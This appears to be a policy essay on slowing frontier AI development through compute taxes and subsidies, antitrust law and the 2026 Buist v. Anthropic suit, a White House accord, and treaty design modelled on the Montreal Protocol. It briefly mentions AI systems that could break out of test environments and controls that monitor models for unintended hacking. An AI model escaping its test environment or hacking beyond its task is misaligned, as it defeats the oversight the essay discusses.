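*A* and *B* are the developer's productivity at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises, which researchers call the "safety tax". A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' performance. Its odds of not causing a disaster are *s*, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

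If computing power becomes more expensive, developers buy less for both purposes. They do less safety work, but their systems are also less capable and therefore easier to make safe. If a developer halves both amounts, its *s* is multiplied by 2^(θβ − α). For identical developers, a higher price makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. With α and β both 0.5, a developer that starts with *s* = 9 and halves both amounts gets these results:

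| Strength of the safety tax, θ | New value of *s* | Chance that it does not cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 93% |

A general tax on computing power could therefore make matters worse. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew, which suggests a fairly low θ. But that finding concerned chatbots, and the difficulty of controlling systems that can break out of a test environment may grow much faster as they improve.

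A government could also charge developers different prices for computing power. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Rivals can hardly compete with the subsidized developer, so it can stop rushing and use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy can be harmful because it speeds the developer up without freeing it from competition. The result depends on developers wanting only to win. If they valued more capable AI for its own sake, they might keep rushing even without a rival.

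In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer works if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. But if it is cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster, subsidising its rival is often safer, because a reckless developer that falls behind cuts more corners to catch up than a cautious one would.

Developers may also differ in skill. In the model, when safety gets considerably harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer, because a clear lead reduces the pressure on that developer. When θ is very high, it is best to give no subsidy.

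Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so the patterns are not mathematically proven. They suggest that officials would need to know a lot about the developers before choosing one to support. For future research, Jensen and colleagues propose studying a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Such a discount would be less risky if evaluators could check that the developer kept its promise.

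### Why competition law can forbid a pause

Without such laws, developers that want to slow down together have to rely on agreements with each other, which American law may forbid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering any justification. These include output restrictions, which are agreements to limit what companies produce or sell.

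Competitors usually agree to restrict output in order to raise prices. They face a prisoner's dilemma in which all would earn more if all produced less, and competition law protects customers by prohibiting such agreements. When companies compete by cutting back on safety, the public would gain from an agreement to stop. But, as Felstead points out, a coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

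Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, and the Court refused to let an industry argue that it was an exception.

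Felstead thinks AI might be treated more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not buying or selling anything. A pause that begins only when a model fails a test is also narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered all their work. But a company's lawyers have to consider that a case could last for years and that a company that lost would owe three times the damages. If a slowdown reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $1.2 billion and the company would owe $3.6 billion.

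The features that make a pause reliable also make it easier to challenge in court. Section 1 plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, but its rivals can't rely on it to pause. A written commitment, a duty to tell rivals about a failed test, inspections and penalties would all make cheating less likely, and would also be evidence of exactly what the companies had agreed. Hiring a common auditor through separate contracts, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still lead another to reduce its output.

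### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want triple damages and an order against the companies' alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

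The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies only on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite the July staff petition.

Plaintiffs suing AI developers over alleged illegal agreements have used a request for permission as evidence. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman answered that OpenAI need not wait for one, and a day later the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already begun. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Companies that expect such arguments may keep their cooperation quiet, making it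 harder for the public to check.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accept each company's right to slow down by itself but object to the "shortcut" of doing so collectively. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. This leaves developers to slow down alone, which few can sustain for long, or to seek legislation that they cannot pass themselves.

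In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, since companies can behave alike without one. This is an obvious weakness in the claim, because the September endorsements were so general that it is unclear what the companies would have agreed to do. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the joint work involved. The case is at an early stage, and class actions like it often take years. Until a court rules, any developer considering a firmer agreement has to allow for the plaintiffs winning.

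### Guidance, waivers and exemptions

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. They have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

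But only Congress can grant a full exemption. Guidelines do not bind courts, and neither guidelines nor a promise by the agencies not to sue would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. An agency waiver of the kind Amodei suggested would therefore not have prevented *Buist v. Anthropic*.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving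 a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Critics of the largest companies agree with the administration on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks until the government takes charge. They are right that companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to release models could easily use the same meetings to discuss prices or agree to keep out a newcomer. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

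Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law offers several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge registered joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits their liability to actual damages. Sharing test methods or incident reports fits these routes fairly well, but an agreement not to train a model does not, because the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' separate research.

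Business opinion was still unsettled in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether coordinating the release of new capabilities needs special protection.

A law that required developers to stop when their models crossed a specified threshold would avoid most of these problems. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals and does not have to trust them to keep a promise. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

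### The White House accord and the missing federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection:

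1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as unintended hacking by the model.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

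The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord contains no new legal requirements and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord has wider support than earlier steps. Musk signed it, although his company was missing from the July petition, and all six companies accepted the principle of outside auditing. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. A company could follow all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility".

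Signing an accord at the White House may not protect the companies from antitrust lawsuits over their regular meetings either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity. An accord that limited the pace of AI development would therefore need a law authorizing it.

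Federal legislation is still at the proposal stage. The White House's plan, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the plan by July. If it passed without strong federal rules, it could remove some of the few binding duties American developers now have, such as those in California.

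In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors without human help), and pacing of the frontier. The first three would mainly show the government what developers were doing, and the other two would limit how fast they could advance AI. A limit that applied to every American developer would let each slow down without falling behind the others. But it would not apply to developers abroad, and Jensen and colleagues warn that governments may regulate too little because they want their own companies to beat foreign ones.

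### A treaty that has to enforce itself

States can refuse to join a treaty, or leave one that no longer suits them. Barrett therefore studied "self-enforcing" treaties, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose each of ten countries can contribute to a shared good. A country that contributes gives up 3.5, and every country, including that one, gains 1. A country that contributes alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so none does. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

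If *k* countries join a treaty and contribute, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. The members contribute only if doing so benefits them as a group, which requires at least four members.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders | 9 |

With four members, no country gains by leaving the treaty. If one left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. With five members, a country that leaves gets 4 instead of 1.5, because the other four carry on. A treaty with all ten would fail for the same reason.

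So only four countries contribute. The four members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, for a total of 26, compared with 65 if everyone took part. Each country would like a treaty to exist but would rather stay out and have others join.

It might seem that greater fear of the shared danger would bring in more members. The next table raises the benefit that each contribution gives every country, while the cost stays at 3.5:

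| Benefit of each contribution to every country | Countries that contribute | Each contributor gets | Each would get if all contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

As the benefit rises from 0.4 to 2, the treaty shrinks from nine members, which is almost every country, to two. When countries value the good more, a smaller group is willing to provide it, so more of the others can safely stay out. Every country joins out of fear only when a country would gain by contributing alone, as in the last row.

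The model describes a total-effort good, in which safety depends on the sum of every country's efforts. If safety instead required restraint from every country, outsiders could not free-ride on the members' efforts, but one refusal would leave everyone unprotected.

### What made the Montreal Protocol work

A treaty can require a minimum number of members before it takes effect. If the treaty in the example needed all ten countries, a country that refused would get 0 instead of 6.5, so each would have a reason to join. But if one refused, the other nine would be tempted to go ahead without it, since a treaty of nine would still give each of them 5.5. A country that expected this could refuse, wait for the others to drop the requirement, and get 9.

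Trade restrictions make staying out less attractive even after the treaty has begun. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 0.5. An outsider then gets *k* − 0.5*k* when the treaty has *k* members. If it joins, it gets (*k* + 1) − 3.5, minus 0.5 for each country still outside.

| Existing members | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Outsider's payoff if it joins |
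|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

With fewer than seven members, outsiders prefer to stay out. Once there are eight, both remaining countries gain by joining, and once they have joined, a country that left would get 4.5 instead of 6.5. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. A minimum participation rule can get the treaty past the tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only with eight members, nobody has to pay or give up trade while it is too small to succeed.

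The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, used both devices. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Members then banned imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later banned exporting the chemicals to those countries and trading with them in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same standards.

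The treaty also made joining affordable for poorer countries. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay these countries' extra costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

Some of this success came from favourable conditions. The American government expected the country to gain from phasing out the chemicals even if other countries did not phase them out, which puts this case in the last row of the earlier table. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest of them, DuPont, was developing substitutes to sell. No country hoped to gain a decisive military advantage by making more of the chemicals than its rivals.

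### Applying the model to the United States and China

A treaty on frontier AI should be easier in one respect than one on the ozone layer, because it needs fewer countries. If only two countries can build the most dangerous systems and neither would hold back alone, the smallest useful treaty includes both, and neither can leave without ending it. The four members in Barrett's example are in the same position, except that here no outsiders do better by staying out. The treaty still depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is complying, and on neither expecting to win the race before the other can respond.

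Talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026 produced more modest results. When Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded. A hotline is mostly a coordination good, because both sides benefit from using it in a crisis and neither has to slow its AI development.

After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), none of the written statements released afterwards included this agreement. The agreement would require restraint from both sides, but without a text or inspections, neither could easily tell whether the other was complying. The talks may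 still build some of the trust needed to cooperate in a stag hunt, but they have not yet tested whether either government would give up a lead.

The closest equivalent to Montreal's trade bans is control over advanced chips, which AI developers need and few companies can make. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls may preserve an American lead, which would give American companies time to slow down. But Montreal's bans worked because a country could escape them by complying. Chip controls would give China no reason to join a treaty if it would face the same controls either way. A treaty could offer access to some chips in return for inspections, though those chips would also make it easier for China to race later.

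Most countries have no frontier developers and are more like the outsiders who get 4. They benefit from American and British testing and safety research without paying for them. Safety research gets less money as a result, which matters for a total-effort good, but this does not make anyone's model more dangerous. Their participation matters more if a treaty succeeds, because developers would then have a reason to move their computers to a country without rules. Getting these countries to join early would prevent this. Following the Montreal Protocol's example, members could offer poorer countries access to models and help with testing if they apply the common rules.

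Developers that publish their models' weights are a harder problem, as their best models are only some months behind the frontier. Suppose they are three months behind and a treaty makes the leading companies work at half speed. If the open-weight developers continue at full speed, they catch up in six months, after which the treaty would hold back only the developers that obeyed it. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a treaty between the two governments could cover most of them, but only if it also applied to models below the frontier.

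Trade measures are a poor way to control models that are already public. Parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with ozone-destroying chemicals but not containing them, and dropped the idea because customs officers could not identify such goods. Software written with the help of an unsafe model would be just as hard to identify. Restrictions on chips could only delay the training of the next open model.
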